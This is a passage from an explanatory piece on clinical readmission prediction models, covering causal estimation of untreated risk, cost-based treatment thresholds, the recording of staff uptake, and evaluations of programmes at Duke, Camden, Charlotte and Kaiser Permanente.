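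The simplest source is records from before the programme began. Nobody had the programme then, so every outcome is *Y*(0), as Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) explain in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*. Some doctors may already have been phoning frail patients, but those calls are part of usual care and don't distort the estimate as long as they continue. Old records also give an upper limit on how many readmissions the programme can prevent. In the worked example, 600 flagged patients return without the programme, so a programme for flagged patients can prevent at most 600 readmissions.

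A hospital that started its programme in 2017 and relies on records from before then has to assume that today's patients and usual care resemble those of 2016. Some of today's patients may have no counterpart in the old records. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives the example of a model built on adults and then applied to teenagers, for whom it can only extrapolate.

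Training a model on all the records with the programme as an input, then setting that input to "none" for each new patient, can misestimate their risk without the programme. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with PREDICT, a New Zealand model of the five-year risk of heart disease and stroke. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, it gives a risk of 15%. Changing the tablets input to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%, but stopping the tablets would not make her safer. The model leaves out the history of high blood pressure for which doctors prescribe the tablets, so taking them marks a patient as higher risk (confounding by indication). The calculation also keeps her current blood pressure at a healthy 120, though it would probably rise if she stopped.

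Training only on people who don't take the tablets would again give her a predicted risk of about 11%, because those people are already healthier. Ansari and colleagues warn that using treatment as an input can also make a model harder to monitor, since it often raises the predicted risk of patients whom treatment has made safer.

Inverse weighting addresses the problem by making the untreated patients represent all patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same readmission score, and staff gave the programme mainly to those who live alone. The hospital records whether a patient lives alone, but the score doesn't use that information.

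| | Live alone | Live with others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| In the programme | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Untreated | 100 | 480 | 580 |
| Untreated patients who return | 40 (40%) | 72 (15%) | 112 (19.3%) |
| Chance of being untreated | 0.25 | 0.80 | |
| Weight | 1/0.25 = 4 | 1/0.80 = 1.25 | |
| Untreated patients after weighting | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Returns after weighting | 160 | 90 | 250 (25%) |

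Among untreated patients, 19.3% return. This understates the risk the whole group would face without treatment, because it leaves out most of the patients who live alone. Only a quarter of them went untreated, so each untreated patient who lives alone counts as four. After weighting, the untreated patients have the same mix of living arrangements as the full 1,000, and the estimate rises to 25%.

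Now suppose the programme cuts every patient's risk by a third. Enrolling everyone would then lower the whole group's risk to 16.7%, from 25% with no one enrolled. Of the patients currently in the programme, 80 of the 300 who live alone return, and 12 of the 120 who live with others. That is 21.9% of those in the programme, compared with 19.3% of those outside it, so a model that included the programme as an input but left out living alone would make the programme look harmful. A model that ignored the programme would predict 20.4%, the rate under current care.

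A hospital with many patient characteristics can't fill in a table like this by hand. It builds a second model to estimate each patient's chance of going untreated, then trains the score on untreated patients with the weights

$$w=\frac{1}{P(A=0\mid X,L)}$$

where *A* is 0 for a patient without the programme and *L* stands for the other recorded facts that influenced who got it, such as living alone. Facts in *L* don't have to be inputs to the finished score. A hospital might have a social worker's notes on past patients but not want a score that depends on those notes arriving before discharge. The same idea can correct measures of the score's accuracy.

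Data from the control arm of a randomised trial need no weights, because patients were assigned to go without the programme at random. Van Geloven and colleagues describe trials as the only setting where ordinary prediction methods may directly estimate risk both with and without treatment. But trials are often small, and many have strict entry rules. The Michigan control arm is large enough for a rough check on an existing score, but its 124 readmissions are far too few to train a model with thousands of inputs.

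A hospital can also take only the size of the effect from a trial and use it to estimate what treated patients' risk would have been without treatment. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, call this a pragmatic and promising approach for patients who start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. If 20% of treated patients return and trials show that the programme prevents a third of readmissions, their untreated risk was 0.20/(1 − 1/3), or 30%. This estimate is only as precise as the trial's estimate of the effect. Given the range of effects that fits the Michigan results, a treated rate of 20% could mean an untreated risk of about 18% to 29%.

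### The assumptions behind the estimates

The weighting table relies on the equation

$$E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(A=0)\,Y}{P(A=0\mid X,L)}\;\middle|\;X\right]=P(Y(0)=1\mid X)$$

The left side is an average over all patients with characteristics *X*. Each untreated patient who returned adds their weight to the sum, and everyone else adds zero. In the table, this average is 250 divided by 1,000. It equals the untreated risk on the right side only under three assumptions.

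Consistency means that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is their *Y*(0), and a treated patient's is their *Y*(1). This is harder to satisfy if "the programme" was four calls and a pharmacist's visit for one patient and a voicemail for another, because *Y*(1) then has no single meaning. Most versions of the assumption also require that treating one patient doesn't affect another, which fails if phoning flagged patients takes time away from the rest of the ward.

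No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same *X* and *L*, those who got the programme would have fared the same without it as those who didn't get it. If nobody had recorded who lives alone, the analyst would see only that 580 of 1,000 similar patients went untreated, give each of those 580 a weight of 1.72, and get 19.3% again, with nothing in the records to reveal the mistake.

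Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of being left untreated. It is the only one of the three assumptions an analyst can check directly against the data, as *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* notes. Estimates can also be unreliable when positivity barely holds. If staff had treated 396 of the 400 patients who live alone, the other four would each have a weight of 100, and one more readmission among them would move the estimate by ten percentage points.

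A strict threshold violates positivity. If every patient above the threshold gets the programme, their chance of going untreated is zero, and the weight would be one divided by zero. In the worked example, all 2,000 flagged patients were in the programme, so the hospital could not learn from its records that their untreated risk was 30%, however many years of such records it kept. A model could still estimate that risk by extending the pattern it found among low-risk patients, but the hospital would have no way to check the estimate. The risk if treated is just as uncertain for patients below the threshold, since none of them got the programme.

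In practice, hospitals usually don't apply a threshold so strictly. Staff may miss flagged patients who go home on a Sunday, and these patients are useful for comparison if they are otherwise similar to those who leave on other days. Patients who never answer the phone are less useful, because whatever stops them answering may also affect their health. A change in the threshold can also provide a comparison, but only for patients whose risk falls between the old and new thresholds, and only if little else changed in the meantime. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a patient with a 12% risk who would get treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%.

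The surest remedy is to leave some flagged patients out of the programme at random. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a score, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce their care. This objection is much stronger when the programme is known to work than when its effect is unknown.

### The case for causal modelling, and the objections

In their 2019 article, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh also proposed including treatments in prognostic models. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that this was not enough. In their view, a score that triggers help should estimate a patient's risk without treatment, which they call "treatment-naïve" risk. Developers can estimate this only by setting out what would happen to a patient under each option and using methods designed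 for such questions. Otherwise, they warned, models will underestimate risk for high-risk patients, and the error will grow when a hospital updates a successful model.

Lenert and his co-authors responded with *Explicit causal reasoning is preferred, but not necessary for pragmatic value* (2019). That position has some merit when a programme is weak and staff only need a ranking. If a programme prevents a tenth of readmissions, as the Michigan calls may have done, a model trained on the treated records will give the flagged group a risk of 27% instead of 30%. The other patients' risk is 10%, so staff who have time to phone the top fifth will still phone the same people. Intensive care for asthma was so effective that it reversed the ranking. In the worked example, a readmission programme would have to prevent more than two-thirds of flagged patients' readmissions to do that, although a much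 less effective programme could make patients close to the threshold change places.

Sperrin and colleagues concede that causal modelling is far more challenging than pure prediction. One reason is that treatment and illness affect each other over time. Suppose a nurse phones on day three, learns that the patient is breathless, and arranges a home visit. Breathlessness affects both who gets a visit and who returns to hospital, so the analyst has to allow for it. But an earlier call may have reduced the breathlessness by getting the patient to take their tablets, and adjusting for breathlessness in the usual way would hide that benefit. Seyedsalehi, in *Precision psychiatry*, notes that the methods for handling this can be hard to apply and need repeated measurements, which many datasets lack. A hospital can avoid much of the difficulty by studying only one decision, whether to offer the programme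 at discharge.

Causal models may also fit the observed data slightly less well. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied models of this kind to the records of 4 million people in Britain. In a version that could handle several preventive treatments, predicted and observed risk differed by about half a percentage point on average, a larger gap than in earlier models. A revised version reduced the gap to about a tenth of a point, so the loss of accuracy can be very small. But the models relied on assumed causal links between treatments, risk factors and outcomes, which a close match with observed outcomes can't confirm.

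### What current guidance asks for

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state exactly what a model predicts, including the treatment the prediction assumes. For a readmission score, the statement might be "the chance that an adult leaving a medical ward will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days, with usual care and without the post-discharge programme". They recommend adding this kind of statement to TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models, and to PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging their quality.

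The guidance also asks developers to use only inputs from before treatment starts. An early study of more than 17 million British adults shows why. In its model, smoking was associated with a lower risk of dying of COVID-19, probably in part because the model also included lung diseases that smoking causes. The researchers had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, yet France nearly left smokers out of its policies to shield vulnerable people. In a readmission score, "has an appointment within seven days" would cause a similar problem, because the appointment may be part of the programme.

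A patient who dies at home in the second week can't be readmitted, so a programme that kept such patients alive could raise the readmission rate. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, a paper on prostate cancer, makes the general point that a treatment can change the predicted risk of one event by affecting a second event that would prevent the first. Predicting death or readmission as a single outcome, as LACE does, avoids counting a death at home as a success.

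Finally, developers should describe why some patients in the training data were treated and others were not. For a readmission score, that means knowing who was eligible for the programme, who received it and why staff chose them. Billing records might show that a patient had an appointment on day six, but not that a nurse arranged it because the patient seemed confused about her tablets.

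## Setting the threshold and recording what staff do

A hospital that can estimate untreated risk still has to decide how high the risk must be before staff offer the programme. The simplest way to choose this threshold is to compare what the programme costs with what it is likely to save.

### A threshold based on cost

Let *p* be a patient's untreated risk, *e* the share of readmissions that the programme prevents, *R* the cost of a readmission and *C* the cost of the programme for one patient. Without the programme, the expected cost of readmission is *pR*. With it, the hospital spends *C* and the expected cost of readmission falls to *p*(1 − *e*)*R*. The programme saves more than it costs when

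$$p\,e\,R > C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{eR}$$

Suppose the programme costs $500 per patient and prevents 20% of readmissions, and a readmission costs $15,000. The threshold is 500/(0.20 × 15,000), or 16.7%. In the example with 10,000 patients, a flagged patient has a 30% risk, so the programme saves an expected $900, which is more than it costs. For an unflagged patient with a 10% risk, it saves an expected $300, which is less than it costs.

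Many hospitals would flag the woman with heart failure, whose LACE score meant about a 14% risk of readmission, but at these prices giving her the full programme would save at most $420. The pharmacist's check might be worth offering by itself. If it costs $50 and prevents 5% of readmissions, its threshold is 6.7%.

The invented $15,000 is close to the American average. Jiang and Hensche (2023), in *Characteristics Of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions, 2016-2020*, put the average cost of a readmission at $16,300 in 2020, which would lower the threshold to 15.3%. That is the cost of providing the care, and a hospital may save more or less by preventing a readmission. Medicare usually pays for the second stay, so the hospital loses that income if it prevents the stay. A hospital facing a penalty, like the hypothetical one described earlier, may gain far more than the cost of the stay.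 Managers can also add a sum for the harm to the patient. Adding $10,000 to the original $15,000 would lower the threshold to 10%.

The programme's effectiveness is harder to estimate than its cost. Balasubramanian, Andres and Malhotra (2025), in *Outpatient Follow-Up and 30-Day Readmissions*, reviewed 83 studies of one common component, an outpatient visit within 30 days of discharge. The table shows the threshold for different estimates of effectiveness, with the two costs held at $500 and $15,000.

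| Source of the estimate | Readmissions prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits, all pooled studies | 32% | 10.4% |
| Outpatient visits, studies with less risk of bias | 22% | 15.2% |
| Outpatient visits, general inpatients, studies with less risk of bias | 12% | 27.8% |
| Michigan's phone calls, if the small difference was real | 10% | 33.3% |

The weaker studies probably exaggerate the benefit. A patient who returns to hospital on day three cannot attend an appointment on day six, and many studies count such patients as having had no follow-up, which makes follow-up look protective. Even the better studies report only associations, and for general inpatients their margin of error means the reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 20%. At 4%, the threshold would be 83%, and almost no patients would qualify. A hospital that has not tested its own programme therefore can't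 know its threshold to within ten percentage points.

The formula also needs the untreated risk. Suppose a hospital enrols everyone above 16.7%, and the programme cuts a patient's risk from 20% to 16%. A model retrained on the new records will put similar patients at 16%, just below the threshold, and staff will stop offering them the programme that lowered their risk. The same would happen to every patient with an untreated risk between 16.7% and 20.8%.

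### A heart failure model with a cost rule

Bayati, Braverman and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure*, combined a prediction model with a rule of this kind. They built the model on 793 heart failure stays by Medicare patients at a large hospital in Washington, DC, and tested it on 379 later stays. LASSO regression kept 253 of the 3,388 candidate variables. The model's AUROC was 0.66 on the later stays, compared with 0.59 for LACE. The average readmission cost $13,679.

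They then calculated how much the hospital would have saved with programmes of different cost and effectiveness. The savings below are percentages of the total cost of readmissions, and the thresholds follow from the formula above.

| Programme's cost and effect | Threshold | Model chooses patients | LACE chooses patients | Everyone enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, prevents 35% | 6.3% | 26.2% saved | 26.2% saved | 26.2% saved |
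| $800, prevents 25% | 23.4% | 5.4% saved | 1.3% saved | 1.5% saved |
| $1,300, prevents 35% | 27.2% | 3.8% saved | 0.5% saved | 3.2% lost |
| $1,800, prevents 35% | 37.6% | 0.8% saved | Nothing saved | 17.8% lost |

If a programme is cheap and effective, the hospital should enrol everyone and doesn't need a score. If it is very expensive, almost nobody qualifies. The model is most useful for programmes priced between these extremes. At $1,300, it turns a loss into a small saving and prevents 18.2% of readmissions, while LACE, with an AUROC only 0.07 lower, prevents 2.6%. Saving the most money is not always best for patients. With the $800 programme, enrolling the patients the model selects prevents 17.4% of readmissions, but enrolling everyone would prevent 25% and still save a little.

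All of these savings depend on how effective the programme is assumed to be. Bayati and colleagues took effectiveness rates of 25% and 35% from the range in published studies and applied the same rate to every patient. They also assumed that the programme and a readmission each cost the same for everyone. They used data from past patients and noted that a randomised experiment would be a more rigorous test. The assumption that the programme is equally effective for everyone may well be wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe several studies in which follow-up had little or no association with readmission among patients at very low or very high risk.

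### When staff time is short

A cost threshold assumes that staff can reach everyone above it. If they have time for only some, they can rank the patients by risk and work down the list until time runs out. The working threshold is then the risk of the last patient they reach. Duke's cut-off of 21, which marked the top quarter of patients, was this kind of threshold. If staff have time left after reaching everyone above the cost threshold, it may still be worth continuing down the list, since one more call by a salaried nurse with a free hour costs the hospital very little.

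*Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies such limits to a model built on 617,841 discharges from 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals. Of the 5% of patients with the highest scores, 74.3% returned within 30 days, compared with 57.2% of the top 10% and 43.1% of the top 20%. These figures may include planned returns. If a programme prevented a fifth of readmissions, staff would have to treat 6.7, 8.7 and 11.6 patients in these groups, respectively, to prevent one.

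At $500 a patient and $15,000 a readmission, a programme breaks even when staff treat 30 patients for each readmission they prevent, so on the Mayo figures it looks worthwhile at all three sizes. But those figures are averages over everyone enrolled, and a manager deciding whether to expand the programme should look only at the patients it would add. Expanding from the top 10% to the top 20% would add patients of whom about 29% return, and staff would treat about 17 of them to prevent one readmission. That is still worth paying for, although it is about twice as many patients per readmission prevented as the average for the top 10%.

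More than two-thirds of the Mayo readmissions happened within 14 days. When Alkayali and colleagues tried to predict returns in the second week alone, only 16% of the patients with the top 5% of risk scores came back in that week. Staff would have to treat 31 patients to prevent one such return, which is just past the break-even point.

A score is also more useful if it is ready early. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, used the records of 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital to simulate a clinician who could see eight patients a day. LACE was available only on the day of discharge, while another model was ready as soon as surgery ended. The two ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 for LACE and 0.73 for the early model. When the clinician worked only on Mondays, they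 saw 155 patients who later returned if they used the early model and 91 if they used LACE, because LACE could identify only patients going home that day. When the clinician worked Monday to Friday, the gap narrowed to 502 against 456.

A hospital can sometimes increase the staff time available. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) studied a hypothetical intensive care unit with three free beds and found that converting surgical beds for the sickest patients recovered some of the benefit lost to the shortage. A readmission programme could similarly pay staff to work overtime. This raises *C*, so the threshold for the extra patients should be higher.

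### How uptake changes the size of the loop

Few hospitals deliver a programme to every patient they flag. If *u* is the share of flagged patients who get it, and those patients are a random sample, the observed readmission rate in the flagged group is

$$\text{untreated risk}\times(1-u\,e)$$

For the 2,000 flagged patients in the worked example, with an untreated risk of 30% and a programme that cuts it by a third, this gives:

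| Flagged patients who get the programme | Flagged patients who return | Observed rate | Observed-to-expected ratio | Readmissions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30% | 1.00 | 0 |
| A quarter | 550 | 27.5% | 0.92 | 50 |
| Half | 500 | 25% | 0.83 | 100 |
| Three-quarters | 450 | 22.5% | 0.75 | 150 |
| All | 400 | 20% | 0.67 | 200 |

The share of flagged patients who get help can easily fall to about half without anyone intending it. If staff notice 80% of the flags and offer the programme to 80% of those patients, and 80% of those offered it accept, the share is only 51%.

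Now suppose 500 of the 2,000 flagged patients returned, and nobody recorded who got the programme. It may have reached half of them and cut their risk by a third, or reached everyone and cut their risk by a sixth. It may also have reached nobody, in which case the score was too high. All three produce the same 25% return rate, and more patients or better statistics would not show which one happened. In the first case, an analyst with a record of who got the programme would see that 200 of the 1,000 treated patients returned and 300 of the 1,000 untreated ones, and could recover the 30% risk without treatment.

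That simple comparison works only if chance decided who got help. If nurses enrolled the sicker patients, confounding by indication would make the programme look worse than it is. To correct for that, the analyst would need to know what the nurses knew. Some of that is in the medical record, but a nurse's impression that a patient's daughter will cope is lost unless somebody writes it down at the time.

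### What to record for each discharge

| What to store | Details | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Score and model version | The score staff could see, its date and time, its inputs and the threshold in force | Analysts can tell a change in the patients from a change in the model |
| Whether anyone saw it | Who opened the list or flag, and when | A flag that nobody saw is different from one that staff considered and rejected |
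| What staff offered | Each part of the programme, with dates, for unflagged patients too | Staff also help people whom the score missed |
| What the patient received | Calls answered, appointments attended and medication checks completed, with dates | An unanswered call is unlikely to prevent a readmission |
| Why staff overrode the score | A short reason, both for flagged patients left out and for unflagged patients enrolled | Analysts can compare treated and untreated patients who were otherwise alike |

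With the dates, an analyst can tell a patient who skipped an appointment from one who was already back in hospital, which the weaker follow-up studies failed to do. The hospital also needs to find out about deaths and about readmissions elsewhere. In the later stays that Bayati and colleagues studied, 48% of readmissions were to other hospitals, and they knew this only because Medicare supplied the data.

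American rules require part of this list. To earn federal certification, health record software must let users export feedback on decision support, including the action taken, the user, the date and the location, according to *Decision support interventions* (2025), a government guide. But an official explainer, *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), describes this requirement as applying to "evidence-based" tools, a separate category from predictive models. The required fields also omit the model version and whether the patient received the care. A hospital that records only the required fields will probably lack the data to correct its score later.

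### The Epic score at Duke

Duke was careful in introducing Epic's readmission score but still lacked some of these records. It considered building its own model or buying one from another company, and chose Epic's after weighing quality, cost and ease of use. A group of doctors, case managers, statisticians and computing staff then met every quarter to check whether the cut-offs of 14 and 21 still divided patients as intended, and how well the score predicted readmission in each hospital and department.

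Across 112,409 discharges in 2018 and 2019, the cut-offs needed no change and the AUROC varied by less than 7%. The AUROC differed more between departments. At Duke University Hospital, it was 0.71 for heart patients and 0.61 for cancer patients, but the software allowed only one set of cut-offs for everyone.

Gallagher and colleagues report that the readmission rate at the three hospitals was also stable over those two years. They give no rate for the period before Duke switched the score on, so readers can't tell from their figures whether readmissions fell. A steady rate after launch could mean the programme had no effect, or that it lowered the rate in the first weeks and kept it there.

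The evidence on what staff did is also incomplete. The paper doesn't report how often they looked at the score. It does count the help patients received, but those counts mostly cover ordinary discharge arrangements such as transport, home health visits and equipment. It has no separate counts for the 48-hour phone call, the seven-day appointment or the pharmacist's check, which are the steps the score was supposed to prompt.

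On the general medicine wards of Duke University Hospital, 66% of patients received at least one of the arrangements counted in the paper. The published accuracy figures imply that about 39% of patients on the wards had a high-risk score, so at least a quarter of all patients got some help without one. Those who got help had an average score of 22.5, compared with 19.3 for the rest, which suggests that the score was only loosely related to who got help. Staff would have arranged transport for many of these patients even without a score.

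Duke's team also evaluated the score using each patient's highest value during the stay. A patient who scored 23 on Tuesday and went home on Friday with a 17 counted as high risk, although the doctor arranging the discharge would have seen a yellow flag instead of a red one. Storing the score that staff saw would avoid this mismatch.

### Why staff stopped using the score

Several years later, another Duke team, which included Gallagher, investigated why use of the score had declined (Sperber, Haas and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*). The team held three workshops, each with 5 to 10 clinicians, including case managers, therapists and junior doctors. They used system dynamics, a method that maps how the parts of an organisation affect one another over time. They first presented the work at a conference in 2025.

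Many staff did not know that the score existed or what it could do. Training had declined as people changed jobs and the COVID-19 pandemic took up their time, and new case managers had not been taught about the score, according to a Duke Bass Connections poster on the project. Doctors wanted evidence that the score worked and said they had time only for scores that immediately changed a decision. Some junior doctors and case managers saw little point in consulting it because others made the final discharge decisions.

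Staff also had little chance to see the score work. Most patients aren't readmitted whatever staff do, and when one is, a different team may be on duty. Staff see length of stay every day, and pressure to shorten it can conflict with efforts to prevent readmissions.

Part of the decline may be a sign of success, because case managers had learned which patients the score flagged and had begun asking those patients more questions without checking it. The score marked risk with coloured dots, and one case manager told the Duke team that "without even looking at the dots we are using it". This case manager would appear as a non-user in a log of who opened the score, even though the score had changed patients' care. This makes uptake hard to measure and is a good reason to record the care itself for every patient.

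The researchers turned the workshop findings into a simulation in which Medicare's penalty makes managers care about readmissions, and their interest leads to training and use of the score. As readmissions fall, the penalty shrinks and managers lose interest. The 2025 conference version, *Learning from the Adoption of a Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool*, by Sperber, Gao and colleagues, gives the equations, which start with a readmission rate of 5% and a target of 2.5%. Solving these equations for the long run gives a rate of about 3.3%, when trained staff use the score only about a third of the time. If managers have five times as many competing priorities, the rate settles at about 4.3%. The rate falls below the target only if staff need to see far fewer prevented readmissions to believe the score works.

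The researchers invented the simulation's inputs. They also assumed that every alert identifies a patient who would otherwise return and that acting on it always prevents the readmission. These numbers are therefore not forecasts for Duke. The workshops were small and relied on what people remembered. But the simulation shows how staff could use a score less over time because the programme is working.

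If staff acted on the flag less often over time, the accuracy figures would also change. Suppose that in the worked example every flagged patient gets the programme in the first year, but only half do by the third. The positive predictive value rises from 20% to 25% and the AUROC of the flag from 0.58 to 0.61, while 100 more patients are readmitted than in the first year. Without a record of how many flagged patients got the programme, the hospital would probably conclude that its score had improved.

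## Testing whether the programme prevents readmissions

A hospital with a complete log knows which patients got the programme. To learn whether it prevented any readmissions, analysts must also estimate how many of those patients would have come back without it, which requires a comparison group. The two easiest comparisons are with patients who did not take part and with the same patients a few months earlier. The error in either comparison can be larger than the effect of a typical programme.

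### Patients who take part and patients who don't

Confounding by indication makes a programme look worse than it is, but letting patients refuse often has the opposite effect. People who accept help after discharge tend to have a working phone, a stable home and some energy to look after their health, and many of them would have done fairly well without the programme.

*Ambulatory intensive multidisciplinary telehealth for high risk discharges* describes 191 patients who joined a programme of video visits, home nursing and remote monitoring. Within 30 days, 18% of them were back in hospital, compared with 31% of eligible patients who declined and 26% of a comparison group with similar readmission scores. The programme's apparent benefit is therefore 13 readmissions prevented per 100 patients in the first comparison and 8 in the second. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because the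 scores don't measure willingness to take part.

AIRTIGHT, a trial at two hospitals in Charlotte, North Carolina, provides a check on this kind of comparison. A model with 71 inputs identified patients whose risk of readmission was above about 20%. Within three days of admission, a computer program randomly assigned them to usual care or to a referral for "Transition Services". For 30 days, patients who took up the referral could see a clinician at a special clinic, or by video at home with a paramedic present. A pharmacist reviewed their medicines, and a team member contacted them at least once a week.

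McWilliams, Roberge and colleagues (2017) reported early results in *Aiming to Improve Readmissions through Integrated Hospital Transitions (AIRTIGHT)*. There were about 7 readmissions among participants (5.6%), compared with the 15 (12%) expected from their risk scores. The researchers also warned that 67% of the high-risk patients had not taken part. The final results covered 1,876 patients.

| Group | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days |
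|---|---|---|
| Referred and took part | 236 | 10.6% |
| Referred but did not take part | 699 | 16.7% |
| Everyone referred | 935 | 15.2% |
| Usual care | 941 | 16.3% |

An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone randomly assigned to the programme with everyone randomly assigned to usual care, whether or not they took part. The difference between these groups was 1.1 percentage points in the programme's favour, which is consistent with anything from a 4.4-point reduction in readmissions to a 2.2-point increase. Patients who took part did better than those in usual care by 5.7 points, but that comparison is less reliable because participation was not randomly assigned.

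Judging a programme partly on patients who never used it may seem unfair. One remedy is to assume that a referral does nothing for patients who ignore it. The whole 1.1-point gap then comes from the quarter who took part, so the effect on them is about four times as large, or a little over 4 points. Using a related method, the trial team estimated a reduction of 4.0 points, with a range from a 17-point reduction to a 9-point increase. The data are therefore consistent with either a useful programme that too few patients joined or a programme with no effect.

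### The same patients before and after

An analyst can compare patients with their own past instead of with other people, but this can mislead because most programmes enrol patients when their health is unusually poor.

Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 30% chance of going into hospital in any six months, regardless of whether they were admitted in the previous six. A hospital enrols the 300 who were admitted between January and June. Between July and December, 90 of them are admitted. The share admitted falls from 100% to 30% even if the programme has no effect. This is called regression to the mean. People chosen because a measurement was extreme tend to be closer to average the next time. Real patients differ in their lasting risk, so the fall is usually smaller, but some fall is likely whenever patients are enrolled partly because of a bad spell.

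The best-known demonstration comes from Camden, a poor city in New Jersey. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers searched daily hospital data for people with repeated admissions, several chronic illnesses and problems such as homelessness or drug use. Under 0.5% of the city's residents fitted this description, and they accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited these patients at home, went with them to the doctor and helped them apply for benefits, typically for about three months. The surgeon Atul Gawande made the approach, known as hotspotting, famous in a 2011 *New Yorker* article, and other cities copied it.

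In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or usual care. They could trace 782 of them in the hospital records.

| | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 393 | 389 |
| Admissions per patient, 7 to 12 months before enrolment | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Admissions per patient, last 6 months before enrolment | 1.72 | 1.78 |
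| Readmissions per patient, 6 months after discharge | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| Readmitted at least once in those 6 months | 62.3% | 61.7% |

In both groups, admissions rose sharply before enrolment and fell afterwards. To qualify, a patient needed at least one admission in the six months before the stay at which they enrolled, so the chance of admission in that period was 100% by design. Afterwards it was 62.3% in the programme group. An evaluator who looked only at that group would have reported a 38-point fall, but the chance fell by just as much in the usual-care group. The result also depended on the baseline, because the programme group's chance of admission was 29 points higher after enrolment than it had been 12 to 18 months before.

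After adjustment for age and earlier admissions, the readmission rate was 0.8 points higher in the programme group, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher. This interval rules out a reduction of more than about six points, but the trial was too small to detect a modest one.

Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that linking patients with such complex needs to existing services may not be enough. The Coalition also missed its goal of giving every patient a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven. It managed both for only 28%, partly because some patients had no phone or stable home and doctors had few free appointments. Meanwhile, the Coalition's citywide campaign for early appointments was improving usual care too.

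*Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same trial, found that greater participation was associated with lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. Some of the team work for the Coalition, and the analysis loses part of randomisation's protection against bias, so it supports running another trial but only weakly supports overturning the original result.

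A well-calibrated readmission score is less exposed to regression to the mean than a rule based on past admissions, because the score is a forecast and already allows for temporary bad spells. Comparing high-scoring patients with their own past would still mislead, because recent admissions helped to raise their scores. Whole hospitals also regress to the mean, so a manager who launches a programme after the worst year on record will probably see an improvement whether or not the programme works.

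The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial, deals with the problem by leaving patients in usual care for two to eight months before their programme starts, so that researchers can see how far the use of care falls without the programme.

### Kaiser Permanente's Transitions Program

Kaiser Permanente Northern California insures its members and runs the hospitals and clinics that treat them. Its 21 hospitals used to follow up patients with complex needs in different ways. Between January 2016 and May 2017, it combined these efforts into one Transitions Program. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) describes the program in detail.

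At 6 a.m. on the day a patient is due to leave, the record system calculates the patient's risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days. It automatically assigns every patient with a risk of 25% or more to the programme. Kaiser built the risk model from records of 2010 to 2013, before the programme existed, so the programme had not affected the outcomes in those records.

| Predicted risk | First days at home | Until day 30 |
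|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Usual care, as the discharging doctor sees fit | Usual care |
| 25% to 45% | Phone call within 24 to 48 hours, primary care visit within 2 to 5 days | One call a week, more if needed |
| 45% or more | The same | Calls every other day in the first week, two in the second, then one a week |

Among patients who score above the threshold, those without social support get the more frequent calls regardless of their exact score. A case manager introduces the programme at the bedside before the patient goes home. On the first call, the case manager reviews the discharge instructions, checks for misunderstandings, and can bring in a pharmacist or social worker.

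The programme was far from fully delivered. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients*, staff reached only 35.7% of patients on the first attempt. But they kept trying, and recorded an average of 5.82 contacts per patient over the 30 days.

The main evaluation is Marafino, Escobar and colleagues' *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, published in the *BMJ* in August 2021. It used data on 1,539,285 hospital stays by 739,040 patients between June 2010 and December 2018. Of these stays, 411,507 came after the launch, and the system assigned 80,424 of those (19.5%) to the programme.

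This strict threshold violates positivity because, after the launch, the system assigned every high-risk patient to the programme. To find a comparison group, the researchers ran the same model on the records of patients from before the launch. These "shadow" scores identify the earlier patients whom the system would have assigned if the programme had existed. Choosing both groups by the same rule also accounts for regression to the mean, because any natural decline should affect both.

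### Difference-in-differences

Suppose 27% of patients with high scores were readmitted before the programme launched and 24% afterwards. These figures are invented but close to Kaiser's average rates. Some of the three-point fall might have happened anyway, because much else changed between 2010 and 2018, including Medicare's penalties, the medicines available and the way hospitals record diagnoses. Patients with scores below 25% experienced the same changes without the programme, so analysts can use them to estimate how much the high-scoring patients' rate would have changed without it.

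| Score | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 27.0% | 24.0% | −3.0 points |
| Below 25% | 9.5% | 9.0% | −0.5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2.5 points |

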